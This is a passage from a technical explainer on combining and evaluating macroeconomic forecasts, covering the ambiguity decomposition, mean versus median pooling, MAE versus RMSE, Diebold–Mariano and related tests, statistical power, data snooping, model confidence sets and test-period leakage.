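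Let $f_1,\dots,f_n$ be the forecasts of an outcome $y$, and let $\bar f$ be their mean. Each model's error is the error of the mean forecast plus the model's distance from the mean forecast:

$$f_i-y=(\bar f-y)+(f_i-\bar f)$$

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term, $2(\bar f-y)(f_i-\bar f)$. The distances from a mean add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel when we average over the models. What remains is

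$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(f_i-y)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The mean forecast's squared error equals the models' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean. For the first quarter in the table, these averages are 1.20 and 0.56, so the mean forecast's squared error is 0.64 and its error is 0.8.

Machine-learning researchers call this the ambiguity decomposition and credit it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for unequal weights, as long as they are non-negative and sum to one. The result holds on every date and needs no assumption about bias or correlation. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) also derives a version for the expected errors of statistically interchangeable members. In that version, the mean forecast's expected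 squared error is the members' shared squared bias plus their variance minus their spread. Adding members does not reduce the shared bias.

Averaging the identity over dates shows that the mean forecast's mean squared error (MSE) cannot exceed the members' average MSE. In the table, these are 2.01 and 2.70. The bound on the RMSE takes one more step, because the square root of 2.70 is 1.64, which is more than the members' average RMSE of 1.57. Write $R_i$ for the RMSE of model $i$ and $\overline{e_ie_j}$ for the average over dates of the product of two models' errors. That average never exceeds $R_iR_j$, so

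$$\text{MSE}(\bar f)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n\overline{e_ie_j}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^nR_iR_j=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nR_i\right)^2$$

and the mean forecast's RMSE is at most the average of the members' RMSEs. For the MAE the argument is shorter. On any date, the size of the average error is at most the average size of the errors, since errors of opposite sign cancel and errors of the same sign simply average. This carries over to the average across dates.

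In their lecture notes *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan use Jensen's inequality to derive the same kind of result for every scoring rule with the right curvature, including the logarithmic score for probabilities. In *Interpreting Point Predictions* (2016), Manski points out that much of the "wisdom of crowds" in published comparisons has this algebraic basis.

The bounds are also a quick check on published tables. If all the scores cover the same dates and the mean forecast's RMSE is above the average of its members' RMSEs, either the table contains a mistake or the forecast labelled as the mean is something else. A table in a study of Chinese GDP breaks the bounds in this way.

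### Why the guarantee says nothing about the best model

The decomposition compares the mean forecast's MSE with the average of the members' MSEs. For the mean forecast to beat the best member as well, the spread has to be larger than the gap between the average MSE and the best member's MSE. In the table, the spread is 0.69 and the gap is 2.70 − 1.00 = 1.70, so Model A alone is much more accurate than the mean forecast. For two models, requiring the spread to exceed the gap is equivalent to the earlier condition on accuracy and correlation.

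A model that differs from the others because it is wrong raises the average error along with the spread, so the formula is not a reason to add models simply because they disagree. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) makes this point and cites earlier work that found no meaningful correlation between the spread of economists' forecasts and the error of their mean.

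A better way to judge a model is to remove it and see how the combined forecast's error changes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) ranks models by how much worse the best remaining team is without them. A simpler version is to drop one model from the table at a time. Dropping Model A raises the mean forecast's RMSE from 1.42 to 1.70, dropping Model B raises it to 1.58, and dropping Model C lowers it to 1.07. Model C is often far from the mean forecast, but including it makes that forecast less accurate.

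Surveys of economists fit the algebra. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari treated each question in the Survey of Professional Forecasters as a contest, which gave 15,455 contests across 20 economic indicators and five horizons. The mean forecast was more accurate than every participant in only 1.5% of them. The average error was about 22% of the true value for a participant picked at random, about 20% for the mean forecast, and about 15% for the winners. No one could have achieved the winners' 15% in practice, because the winner varied between contests and nobody knew in advance who it would be.

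McNees (1992), in *The uses and abuses of ‘consensus’ forecasts*, found that about a third of individual forecasters beat the consensus on any given macroeconomic variable. But every forecaster did relatively poorly on some variable, which is a good reason to use the consensus for a whole set of variables. Armstrong (2001), in a review also called *Combining Forecasts*, found that equal weights gave an average gain of 12.5% over the typical member, with gains ranging from 3% to 24% across 30 comparisons. Some combinations also beat their best component, but only under what Armstrong calls ideal conditions.

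The gain over the average member grows quickly at first and then levels off. If $n$ unbiased forecasts have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the correlation $\rho$, the mean forecast has an MSE of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging five forecasts removes 80% of the part of the error that averaging can remove, and averaging ten removes 90%. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026) reports a similar result for real survey forecasts, where averaging five to ten forecasters gave nearly all the gain. The gains were larger for inflation than for growth.

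### The median forecast has a weaker guarantee

Suppose that growth is 2% and three models predict 2%, 3% and 3%. Their absolute errors are 0, 1 and 1 percentage points, which average 0.67. The median forecast is 3%, and its error of 1 point is larger than that average. The mean forecast has an error of 0.67 points, equal to the average, because no forecast is too low to offset the two that are too high.

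There is still a limit to how bad the median can be. Take an odd number $n$ of members and suppose that the median forecast is too high by $d$. The median member and the $(n-1)/2$ members above it are then all too high by at least $d$. That makes $(n+1)/2$ members with an absolute error of $d$ or more, so the members' average absolute error is at least $d(n+1)/(2n)$. The same argument works if the median is too low. Rearranging and averaging over dates gives

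$$\text{MAE of the median forecast}\;\le\;\frac{2n}{n+1}\times\text{average MAE of the members}$$

For an odd number of members, the factor is $2n/(n+1)$, which is 1.5 for three members, 1.67 for five, and close to 2 for a large group. The example with errors of 0, 1 and 1 reaches the limit exactly. For an even number of members, the factor is $2n/(n+2)$. This gives 1 for two members, as expected, since the median of two forecasts is their mean. The factor for an odd number of members also applies to the RMSE.

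In a less extreme case in the table, the median forecast has an MAE of 1.50, compared with the models' average of 1.32, and an RMSE of 1.73, compared with their average of 1.57.

The median has one advantage over the mean. On any single date, it is at least as close to the outcome as at least half of the members' forecasts, because every forecast on the side of the median away from the outcome has an error at least as large. In the survey data, the mean forecast beat most participants in only 67% of contests. McNees calls properties like the median's tautological, since they would hold for any set of forecasts, good or bad.

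The median forecast is at least as accurate as two of the three models in every quarter of the table. But over the four quarters together, two of the models are more accurate than the median forecast, because Model B beat it in the first three quarters and Model A in the last.

### What a group's average error tells a reader

The mean of the members' errors is still useful because it is the error to expect from picking one model from the group at random and using it throughout. Half the models have errors at or below the median. The mean and median may be the right numbers for a reader who wants to know whether random forests as a class suit a problem and can't tell in advance which version will do best.

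The mean and median of the models' errors depend heavily on which models are included, however. If the table had included four nearly identical versions of Model C, the mean of the six MAEs would be 1.71 instead of 1.32, and the median would be 2.10 instead of 1.00, even though the forecaster would have no less information.

A failed model does a different kind of damage. Suppose the group also includes a neural network whose training went wrong, so that its forecasts are 20 points too high in every quarter. For the four models together, the summaries of the MAE become:

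| | Three models | With the failed network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 1.25 | 5.64 |
| Median forecast | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Mean of the models' MAEs | 1.32 | 5.99 |
| Median of the models' MAEs | 1.00 | 1.55 |

The median forecast's error is 74% lower than the average model's, but Model A alone has an MAE of 1.00. A large gain over the average model can mean only that the group contains a very bad one. Comparisons between families of models have the same weakness. A group of machine-learning models may have a higher average error than a group of econometric ones because of one network that nobody would have used.

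Failures are not always this easy to see. In one design that Ballarin and colleagues tried for US GDP growth, about a fifth of the 1,000 networks collapsed to forecasts near zero. Such forecasts do not look absurd next to the others, so a rule that removes outliers could leave them in.

### What RMSE and MAE reward

As Models A and B illustrate, MAE and RMSE can rank two models differently. Suppose more generally that one model misses by 1 point in each of $n$ quarters, while another misses by $M$ points in one quarter and is exactly right in the rest. The first model has an MAE and an RMSE of 1. The second has an MAE of $M/n$ and an RMSE of $M/\sqrt n$, so its MAE is lower but its RMSE is higher whenever $M$ is between $\sqrt n$ and $n$. Over 20 quarters, that means any miss between about 4.5 and 20 points. A miss of 10 points, for example, gives an MAE of 0.5 and an RMSE of 2.24.

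In macroeconomic data, the largest forecast errors usually occur in crises. A model that does well outside recessions can therefore have the lowest MAE but a high RMSE. Which measure matters more depends on how the errors affect the person using the forecast.

The best forecast for a given set of beliefs also depends on the measure. Suppose a forecaster thinks growth will be 3% with probability 0.8 and −2% with probability 0.2. The mean of this distribution is 2% and its median is 3%.

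| | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the mean, 2% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Forecast the median, 3% | 1.0 | 5.0 |

A forecaster judged by the MAE should forecast 3% and ignore the risk of a recession, while one judged by the RMSE should forecast 2%, even though the forecaster is sure that growth will not be 2%.

The slopes of the two expected losses show why this holds in general. As the forecast $f$ rises, the expected squared error changes at the rate $2(f-\mathrm E[y])$, which is zero when $f$ is the mean. The expected absolute error changes at a rate equal to the probability that the outcome is below $f$ minus the probability that it is above, which is zero when $f$ is the median. Statisticians call squared error "consistent" for the mean and absolute error "consistent" for the median, as *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) does.

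That work on infectious diseases shows the problem. Its authors were surprised that a naive method beat the model-based forecasts on absolute error, but the model-based forecasts were optimal only for squared error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) found that squared error was the most popular measure in academic work, followed by absolute error and absolute percentage error. An autoregression fitted by least squares estimates the mean, so comparing its MAE with that of a network trained to minimise absolute error puts the autoregression at a disadvantage whenever the outcomes are skewed.

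This suggests pooling by the mean if the score is the RMSE and by the median if it is the MAE. The mean of a set of forecasts has the smallest average squared distance from them, and the median has the smallest average absolute distance. But this is a tendency at most, because the models' forecasts are not a sample of possible outcomes and can all be too high or all too low. In the table with three models, the mean forecast has both a lower MAE and a lower RMSE than the median forecast.

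### Mean, median and trimmed pools in practice

A median uses only the middle of the group, so it loses some information when all the members are sound. If five members' individual errors are independent and normal, the variance of their median is 43% larger than that of their mean. The difference matters much less when the members also share a shock. With a shock variance of 1 and individual variances of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the RMSE is 1.07 for the median and 1.05 for the mean, a gap of 2%.

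In return, the median is robust to failures. Its breakdown point is 50%, as *TimeSeriesScientist* (2025) notes, so nearly half the members can be arbitrarily wrong without making the combined forecast arbitrarily wrong. A single bad member can ruin a mean. A trimmed mean is somewhat less robust than the median but has a lower variance. With three or four members, dropping the highest and lowest forecasts leaves the median, so the trimmed mean is a separate option only with five or more members. Armstrong recommends it for combinations of five or more methods.

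*Battle of the Forecasts* (Mboup and Wurtzel, 2018) is the most thorough comparison of mean and median forecasts for economic data. Mboup and Wurtzel ran 420 Diebold–Mariano tests on forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using squared error, six variables, five horizons, several sample periods and different vintages of the official data. The mean was significantly better in 69 tests and the median in 25. If the two were equally accurate, about 42 tests should be significant at the 10% level they used, so there are probably real differences. These are small, usually under 5% of the RMSE.

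| Variable | Mean significantly better | Median significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 24 | 2 |
| GDP price index | 21 | 0 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 0 |
| Real GDP | 8 | 5 |
| Unemployment rate | 0 | 4 |
| Housing starts | 4 | 14 |

The tests overlap a great deal, since the same quarters appear in several sample periods and the same forecasts are compared with several versions of the outcome. The mean's lead also comes mostly from older data; from 2005 to 2016 the count was 12 to 11. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the survey, has kept the median as its headline figure because the median protects against typing errors in the responses.

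Siqueira Neto and Fontanari used nearly the same survey data but scored absolute errors as a percentage of the outcome. The median was closer than the mean in 50.4% of contests, and its average error was 19% against 20% for the mean, a difference within the margin of error. One would expect the change in the score to change the winner, but neither study gives a forecaster much reason to prefer one pool over the other when the members are competent.

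The choice between mean and median mattered more for Ballarin and colleagues' networks. They built 16 groups of 1,000 networks and scored them on US GDP growth from 2008 to 2019. The mean pool had a lower squared error than the median pool in all 16 groups. In one group, the error relative to that of a constant forecast was 0.785 for the mean and 0.957 for the median. A possible reason is that only a minority of networks predicted the large movements, and their forecasts shifted the mean but had little effect on the median. All 16 comparisons use the same 48 quarters, so they are much weaker evidence than 16 tests on separate data would be.

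The strongest argument for the median comes from epidemiology. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) studied the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which pooled weekly forecasts from many teams, in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Some submissions were far off because of software errors or odd data. Two teams' forecasts differed by orders of magnitude one week, after a spike in reported deaths in Ohio. The mean and the median scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly, and the Hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020.

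The Hub's score belongs to the same family as absolute error, which may have helped the median a little, but the failures were the main reason for its advantage. The median also gave lower forecasts than the mean, which was a disadvantage for cases, where the pools were already too low. When the Hub weighted teams by their past accuracy, the difference between mean and median became less consistent, presumably because teams with a record of failures got little weight in either.

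Wang and colleagues find little consensus in the literature on which average is most accurate. Stock and Watson (2004) favoured the mean, Agnew (1985) favoured the median, and McNees saw no significant difference. They also cite Jose and Winkler, who favoured trimmed means, which drop the extreme forecasts, and winsorized means, which replace them with the nearest remaining ones. In Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's class, the mean beat 91.5% of the students, the trimmed mean 86.4% and the median 68.4%, but over only five questions, which is a very small sample.

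A combined forecast can be less accurate than its best member whichever average is used, even a robust one such as the median. *Synapse* (2025) pooled several pretrained time-series models by their median and measured the MAE relative to that of a naive forecast. The pool's relative MAE was 0.762, lower than that of some members but higher than the best member's 0.728.

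## What a short test period can and cannot show

In the earlier four-quarter example, Model A had an RMSE of 1.00 and Model B an RMSE of 1.51, because B missed the slump by three points. Had the test ended after the third quarter, B's RMSE would have been 0.16 and A's still 1.00. Macroeconomic test periods are longer but still short. Ten years of quarterly data give only 40 forecast errors and perhaps one recession.

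### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. It starts from the difference between the two forecasts' losses in each period, where the loss $L$ can be the squared error, the absolute error or something else:

$$d_t=L(e_{1,t})-L(e_{2,t})$$

The next step is to average these differences over the $P$ forecasts in the test period. The average $\bar d$ is positive if the second forecast was more accurate. The test then compares $\bar d$ with its own sampling error:

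$$DM=\sqrt{P}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_j$ is their covariance with the differences $j$ periods earlier, and $h$ is how many periods ahead the forecasts are made. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

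For Models A and B, the differences in squared error are 0.96, 0.96, 1.00 and −8.00. Their average is −1.27 and their variance is 15.1, so the statistic is −0.65. Although B's RMSE is 51% higher than A's, the difference is far from significant. For the first three quarters alone, the statistic is 89 in B's favour, because the three differences are almost identical and the estimated sampling error is therefore tiny. The test can only measure variation that has already occurred, so a test period with no slump cannot show how the models will perform in one.

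The quantity $\hat\omega^2$ estimates the long-run variance, which allows for correlation over time. Four-quarter-ahead forecasts made in spring and in summer share three quarters, so the same shocks affect both errors. If consecutive loss differences have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation fades geometrically, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance. Forty quarters then contain about as much information as 13 independent ones.

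### Corrections for small samples

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold suggested two changes in 1997. They multiply the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and take the critical value from Student's $t$ distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom. The correction hardly matters for 40 forecasts made one quarter ahead. For 12 forecasts made four quarters ahead, the factor is 0.71 and the critical value is 2.20, so the original statistic has to exceed 3.11.

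This correction still relies on an estimate of the long-run variance, and that estimate can be very poor. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts made six periods ahead. A true variance cannot be negative, but the estimate was negative in about 20% of samples with 16 forecasts and over 40% of samples with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the test statistic infinite and the result automatically significant in a two-sided test.

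A better approach uses fixed-smoothing critical values. These are higher than the usual ones because they allow for error in estimating the long-run variance, which the usual theory treats as known once the sample is large. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotic*, showed that tests using these values reject equal accuracy about as often as they should, even with few forecasts. Harvey and colleagues found that one such test performed best in their simulations of forecasts made several periods ahead.

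Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, give an example where the choice of critical values matters. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter GDP growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic was 2.79 and the corrected one 2.76, both significant. One fixed-smoothing version gave 2.26, below its critical value of about 2.64, and three other small-sample methods also failed to reject equal accuracy. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing result when the two kinds of test disagree.

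Their simulations support this advice, especially for long horizons. With 75 forecasts made 12 periods ahead and no true difference in accuracy, the original test gave a significant result at the 5% level 16% of the time, compared with 11% for the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold version and 5% for a fixed-smoothing version. For forecasts made one period ahead, all three rates were close to 5%.

### When one model contains the other

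A residual hybrid of an autoregression and a forest becomes a plain autoregression if the forest's corrections are all zero, and a pool with an estimated weight becomes one of its members if that weight is 1. In such cases the larger model "nests" the smaller one. If the additional part is useless, the two models' forecasts converge as the estimation sample grows, and the average loss difference and its variance both shrink to zero. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) explains that the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which is based on the ratio of the two, then no longer follows the normal distribution.

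The smaller model also has an advantage. The larger one has to estimate coefficients whose true value is zero, which adds noise to its forecasts. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, write the difference in mean squared error between the smaller model (1) and the larger model (2) as

$$\text{MSE}_1-\text{MSE}_2=-\frac{2}{P}\sum_t e_{1,t}(\hat y_{1,t}-\hat y_{2,t})-\frac{1}{P}\sum_t(\hat y_{1,t}-\hat y_{2,t})^2$$

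If the additional variables are useless, the first term should be near zero, but the second is always negative unless the forecasts are identical. Clark and West remove the second term and test what remains. In their 48 sets of simulations, a test at the 10% level should have rejected equal accuracy 10% of the time. The unadjusted test typically rejected it less than 1% of the time, and the adjusted test about 8%. Their theory is for linear regressions, so it is at best an approximation for a hybrid that contains a forest.

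A significant Clark–West result is evidence that the larger model deserves some weight in a pool, but that model can still be the less accurate of the two. The adjusted difference equals twice the average of $e_1(e_1-e_2)$, which is positive whenever the Bates–Granger formula gives the larger model a positive weight. In the earlier example, with error standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the worse forecast had an optimal weight of 0.32. The test is therefore useful for deciding whether to add a model to a pool, but not for choosing a single model.

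A forecaster choosing between the models needs to know which will have smaller errors when its coefficients are estimated from the available data. Clark and McCracken (2009) developed bootstrap tests for the case where the additional variables have just enough predictive value to offset the noise from estimating their coefficients. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, also treat estimation error as part of the forecasting method. Their approach is popular because the test statistic keeps its normal distribution, but McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, found a counterexample where the statistic grows without limit even though the forecasts are equally accurate. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, added random noise to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano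 statistic to deal with the problem.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Even a perfectly calibrated test will miss most real improvements if the test period is short. Suppose that both models' errors are normal, unbiased and independent over time, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two models, and that the better model's RMSE is $g$ times the worse one's. The average difference in squared error is then $1-g^2$ in units of the worse model's error variance, and the expected statistic is approximately

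$$\sqrt{P}\,\frac{1-g^2}{\sqrt{2\,(1+g^4-2\rho^2g^2)}}$$

For a 10% gain, $g$ is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the fraction is 0.19/0.829 = 0.229, and the expected statistic reaches 1.96 at about 73 forecasts. The actual statistic will fall below its expected value about half the time, so 73 forecasts give only an even chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, the expected statistic must be 2.80, which takes about 149 forecasts, or 37 years of quarterly data.

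| True reduction in RMSE | Error correlation | Forecasts for an expected statistic of 1.96 | Forecasts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1,102 | 2,251 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 285 | 582 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 266 | 544 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 73 | 149 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 65 | 132 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 22 | 45 |

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 10% gain takes about 540 quarterly forecasts, or 135 years. A higher correlation reduces the number needed, because shocks that affect both models largely cancel when one model's loss is subtracted from the other's. The low correlation that makes two forecasts worth averaging therefore also makes it hard to tell which one is better.

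Simulations in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements* (Ashley, 2003) give similar figures. Ashley asked how large an observed gain must be to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. When the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and no correlation over time, the worse model's mean squared error must be 1.27 times the better one's with 40 forecasts and 1.18 times with 80. A 10% gain in RMSE is a ratio of 1.23, so it becomes significant between 40 and 80 forecasts. When each model's errors also have a correlation of 0.5 with their own previous values, the required ratios rise to 1.35 and 1.23.

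Showing that a pool is better than its best member can take even longer. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the equal-weight pool's RMSE is almost 5% below the better forecast's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.84. By the same formula, the expected statistic reaches 1.96 after about 520 forecasts, or 130 years of quarterly data. (Tests between two pools of the same members have even less power.) A study that finds no significant gain from pooling in ten or twenty years of data is therefore very weak evidence that pooling doesn't help.

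In short samples, the worse model often has the lower error. If the better model's true error is 10% lower and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the worse model will still have the lower measured error about 7% of the time over 40 quarters, 21% over 12, and 35% over three, which is the length of one comparison for 2023 in a study of Chinese GDP.

### How one quarter can decide the ranking

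These calculations assume normally distributed errors, but crises produce far larger ones. Suppose Model D misses by 2 points in each of 39 ordinary quarters and by 25 points in one crisis quarter, while Model E misses by 1.8 points in each ordinary quarter and by 28 points in the crisis quarter.

| | 39 ordinary quarters, RMSE | All 40 quarters, RMSE | All 40 quarters, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 2.00 | 4.42 | 2.58 |
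| Model E | 1.80 | 4.77 | 2.46 |

Model E is 10% more accurate in every ordinary quarter and has a lower MAE over the whole period, but its RMSE is 8% higher. The crisis quarter contributes at least 80% of each model's total squared error, so the RMSE mostly measures performance in that one quarter.

The Diebold–Mariano statistic for this comparison is −0.82. When the difference in loss is much larger in one quarter than in all the others, it increases both the size of the average and the standard deviation, so for one-quarter-ahead forecasts the statistic approaches 1 or −1, however large that difference is. One extreme quarter can therefore reverse a ranking and hide a consistent advantage, but it can't make the result significant by itself.

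Ashley describes two models of the US wheat market, compared over the 16 quarters from 1996 to 1999. One model's mean squared error was 19% lower than the other's, and a bootstrap test put the significance level of the difference between 0.3% and 3%. Both models had made an extreme error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the difference was 15% and the significance level was between 3% and 14%. Ashley concluded that a result that seems implausibly good with so few observations is probably false.

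The dates of the test period can also change the result even when no quarter is extreme. Shin and Schor, repeating Coroneo and Iacone's analysis, compared professional forecasters' predictions of GDP growth two quarters ahead with a no-change forecast. The forecasters' advantage was significant for 1987 to 1996, with a fixed-smoothing test statistic of 2.72 against a critical value of about 2.45. It was not significant for the next ten years, when the statistic was 1.13, or for the ten years after that, when it was 1.08.

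Dropping a crisis from the test period makes the comparison more stable. Someone who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary times may reasonably leave out 2020, but a finance ministry worried about the next crisis needs the results both with and without it.

### When relative accuracy changes

A forecast breakdown occurs when a model's out-of-sample errors are much larger than its fit to past data had suggested. Overfitting or a change in the economy can cause one. To test for this, a researcher compares each out-of-sample loss with the model's average loss in the data used for estimation, then checks whether the average excess is too large to be due to chance. The test can show that a model has stopped working as expected, but an alternative may have broken down even more badly.

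Detecting changes in two models' relative accuracy over time requires a different test. If one model is more accurate in the first half of the test period and the other is more accurate by the same amount in the second, the average difference is zero and the Diebold–Mariano test will not detect a difference. A fluctuation test computes the statistic over a window that moves through the test period and uses the largest value. The critical value has to be higher than 1.96 because a large value is more likely to occur by chance across many windows. Each window contains only part of an already short sample, so the test can miss quite large changes.

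Giacomini and White's conditional test checks whether information available at the time of the forecast, such as the models' recent errors or the state of the economy, predicts which model will be more accurate next. This would help anyone who wants to change pool weights over the business cycle. However, in simulations reported in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, McCracken (2020) found that the test's power is typically low.

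### Choosing the best of many models

A researcher who compares 20 useless models with a benchmark, using independent tests at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Tests on the same quarters are not independent, but one of many models can still look better by chance. Suppose 50 models and a benchmark are all equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. Over 40 quarters, the lowest RMSE among the models will on average be about 10% below the benchmark's, the same size as the true gain in the power calculation above.

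A researcher can easily reach 50 models, since five algorithms, each with two sets of predictors and five estimation-window lengths, are enough. Trying several weighting schemes for the pool multiplies that number. Testing this many models on the same years is what statisticians call data snooping, and it does not require dishonesty. A researcher who changes a model after disappointing results and retests it on the same years is also data snooping.

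White's reality check tests whether the best of several models beats the benchmark, allowing for the search that selected it. The researcher calculates each model's average gain over the benchmark and records the largest, then builds thousands of artificial test periods by drawing blocks of quarters at random, with replacement. In each one, the researcher recalculates every model's gain, subtracts that model's gain in the real data, and records the largest difference. The largest real gain is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of these differences exceed it.

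Adding many poor models to the comparison can make the reality check less likely to detect a good one. Hansen's test for superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each gain by its standard error and limiting the influence of models that are clearly worse than the benchmark. Both tests are valid only if they include everything the researcher tried, which readers can rarely verify from a published paper.

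### The model confidence set

The reality check needs a benchmark. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, proposed a method that treats all the models alike:

1. Test whether all the models still in the set are equally accurate.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the model that did worst relative to the others and return to step 1.
3. If it does not, stop and keep all the remaining models.

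With tests at the 10% level, the final set contains the best model, or all of the best models if several tie, with a probability of at least 90% in large samples. Repeated testing does not build up errors, because the procedure stops at the first test that fails to reject equal accuracy. Once all the worse models are gone, it can remove one of the best only by rejecting a true hypothesis of equal accuracy, which happens at most 10% of the time.

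The less informative the data are, the more models remain in the set. Hansen and colleagues applied the method to a well-known group of US inflation forecasts. Only a few models remained in the earlier part of the sample, when inflation was volatile and persistent, but many did in the later part, when it was stable. A large set means the data are too few or too uniform to rank the models. It doesn't show that the models are equally good, and a hybrid's inclusion alongside 15 others is no evidence in its favour.

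The same study helped settle a dispute about benchmarks. Stock and Watson found that models using economic activity predicted inflation better than a no-change forecast, while Atkeson and Ohanian found that such models could hardly beat one. Stock and Watson's no-change forecast was the previous month's inflation rate, and Atkeson and Ohanian's was the rate over the previous year. The monthly version was never in the model confidence set, but the yearly one had the lowest mean squared error of all the forecasts in the later period.

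*Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025), a study of forecasts of extreme financial losses, finds that adding poor models to the candidates can make the procedure less likely to remove other inferior models. The guarantee also assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so it no longer holds if a forecaster repeats the procedure each quarter and stops when a favourite model wins. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that stays valid however often the forecaster looks at the results.

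### Leakage from the test period

None of these tests can correct for test-period information that has entered the models. Machine learning researchers call this leakage, and its most common source is tuning. If a researcher chooses the depth of the trees or the size of a network by looking at test errors, the reported error is too low for the same reason that the best of 50 models looks too good. Choosing predictors on the full sample has a similar effect, even if the researcher estimates the coefficients on past data only. A smaller leak comes from standardising each series with its mean and variance over the whole sample.

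Choosing a pool's members by their test errors can make the pool look more accurate than it is, even if every weight is equal. If a researcher pools the five models with the lowest test errors from the 50 equally accurate models above, those five will on average appear about 8% more accurate than the benchmark before any gain from averaging. Researchers can avoid this bias, and the one from tuning, by making all such decisions on a separate validation period before the test period, but this leaves fewer quarters for estimation or for the final test.

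Training a model on revised data is another form of leakage. Revisions also change the outcomes used to score forecasts. Shin and Schor reproduced a comparison of professional forecasters' current-quarter GDP estimates with an autoregression for 1985 to 2007. Against the first official figures, the forecasters' RMSE was 0.81 times the autoregression's, with a p-value of 0.02. Against the figures published a quarter later, the ratio was 0.88 and the p-value 0.07. Archived data, which record what was known on each date, prevent the leakage but exist for fewer countries and series. To address the changing outcomes, a researcher can report results for more than one release.

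A pretrained model's training data may include the test years. A language model trained on news reports about the inflation of 2022 can appear to forecast it. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, cites evidence of this look-ahead bias in language models' inflation forecasts, and so tests TabPFN, a model pretrained only on artificial data. For models trained on real data, the safest test uses only outcomes from after the training data ends. By late 2026, only seven quarters of US GDP growth would be available to test a model trained on data up to the end of 2024. In the example of a 10% gain, the worse of two models would still score better in more than 25% of seven-quarter tests.

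### Getting more from the data

A researcher who cannot wait 37 years can test the models on more series. Panel tests, which *Forecasting* (2020) lists among the extensions of the Diebold–Mariano test, average the loss differences over series as well as over time. If $N$ series have equally variable loss differences and every pair has a correlation of $c$ on the same date, the panel is worth

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}$$

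times as many quarters of a single series. With 20 series and a correlation of 0.2, the multiple is 4.2, so 40 quarters count as about 167. This is enough for 80% power in the example with a 10% gain and an error correlation of 0.9. More series add little after that, because the multiple can never exceed 1/0.2 = 5. It would be lower still in a crisis that hits every series at once. The researcher must also rescale the losses to stop the most volatile series from dominating. And the result is about the average series, so a method that wins across 20 indicators may still be the wrong one for GDP.

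Another option is to report results by episode. *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models* (García-Albán and González-Astudillo, 2026) does this for estimates of current US GDP growth. The paper tests all 16 combinations of four optional features of a dynamic factor model. It measures the effect of each feature by comparing the eight pairs of models that differ only in that feature and averaging the results, both for the whole period from 2015 to 2024 and separately for the quarters before, during and after the pandemic. To measure uncertainty, it resamples whole quarters, keeping each quarter's seven forecasts together because they share an outcome.

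Letting indicators respond to the economy at different speeds lowered squared-error loss by 16.8% on average, the clearest gain of the four. Letting long-run growth change over time lowered it by 13.3%, but with much more uncertainty, and the largest gain came after the pandemic. A single average would not have shown this pattern. However, ten years of data contain only 40 quarters, and each episode has even fewer.

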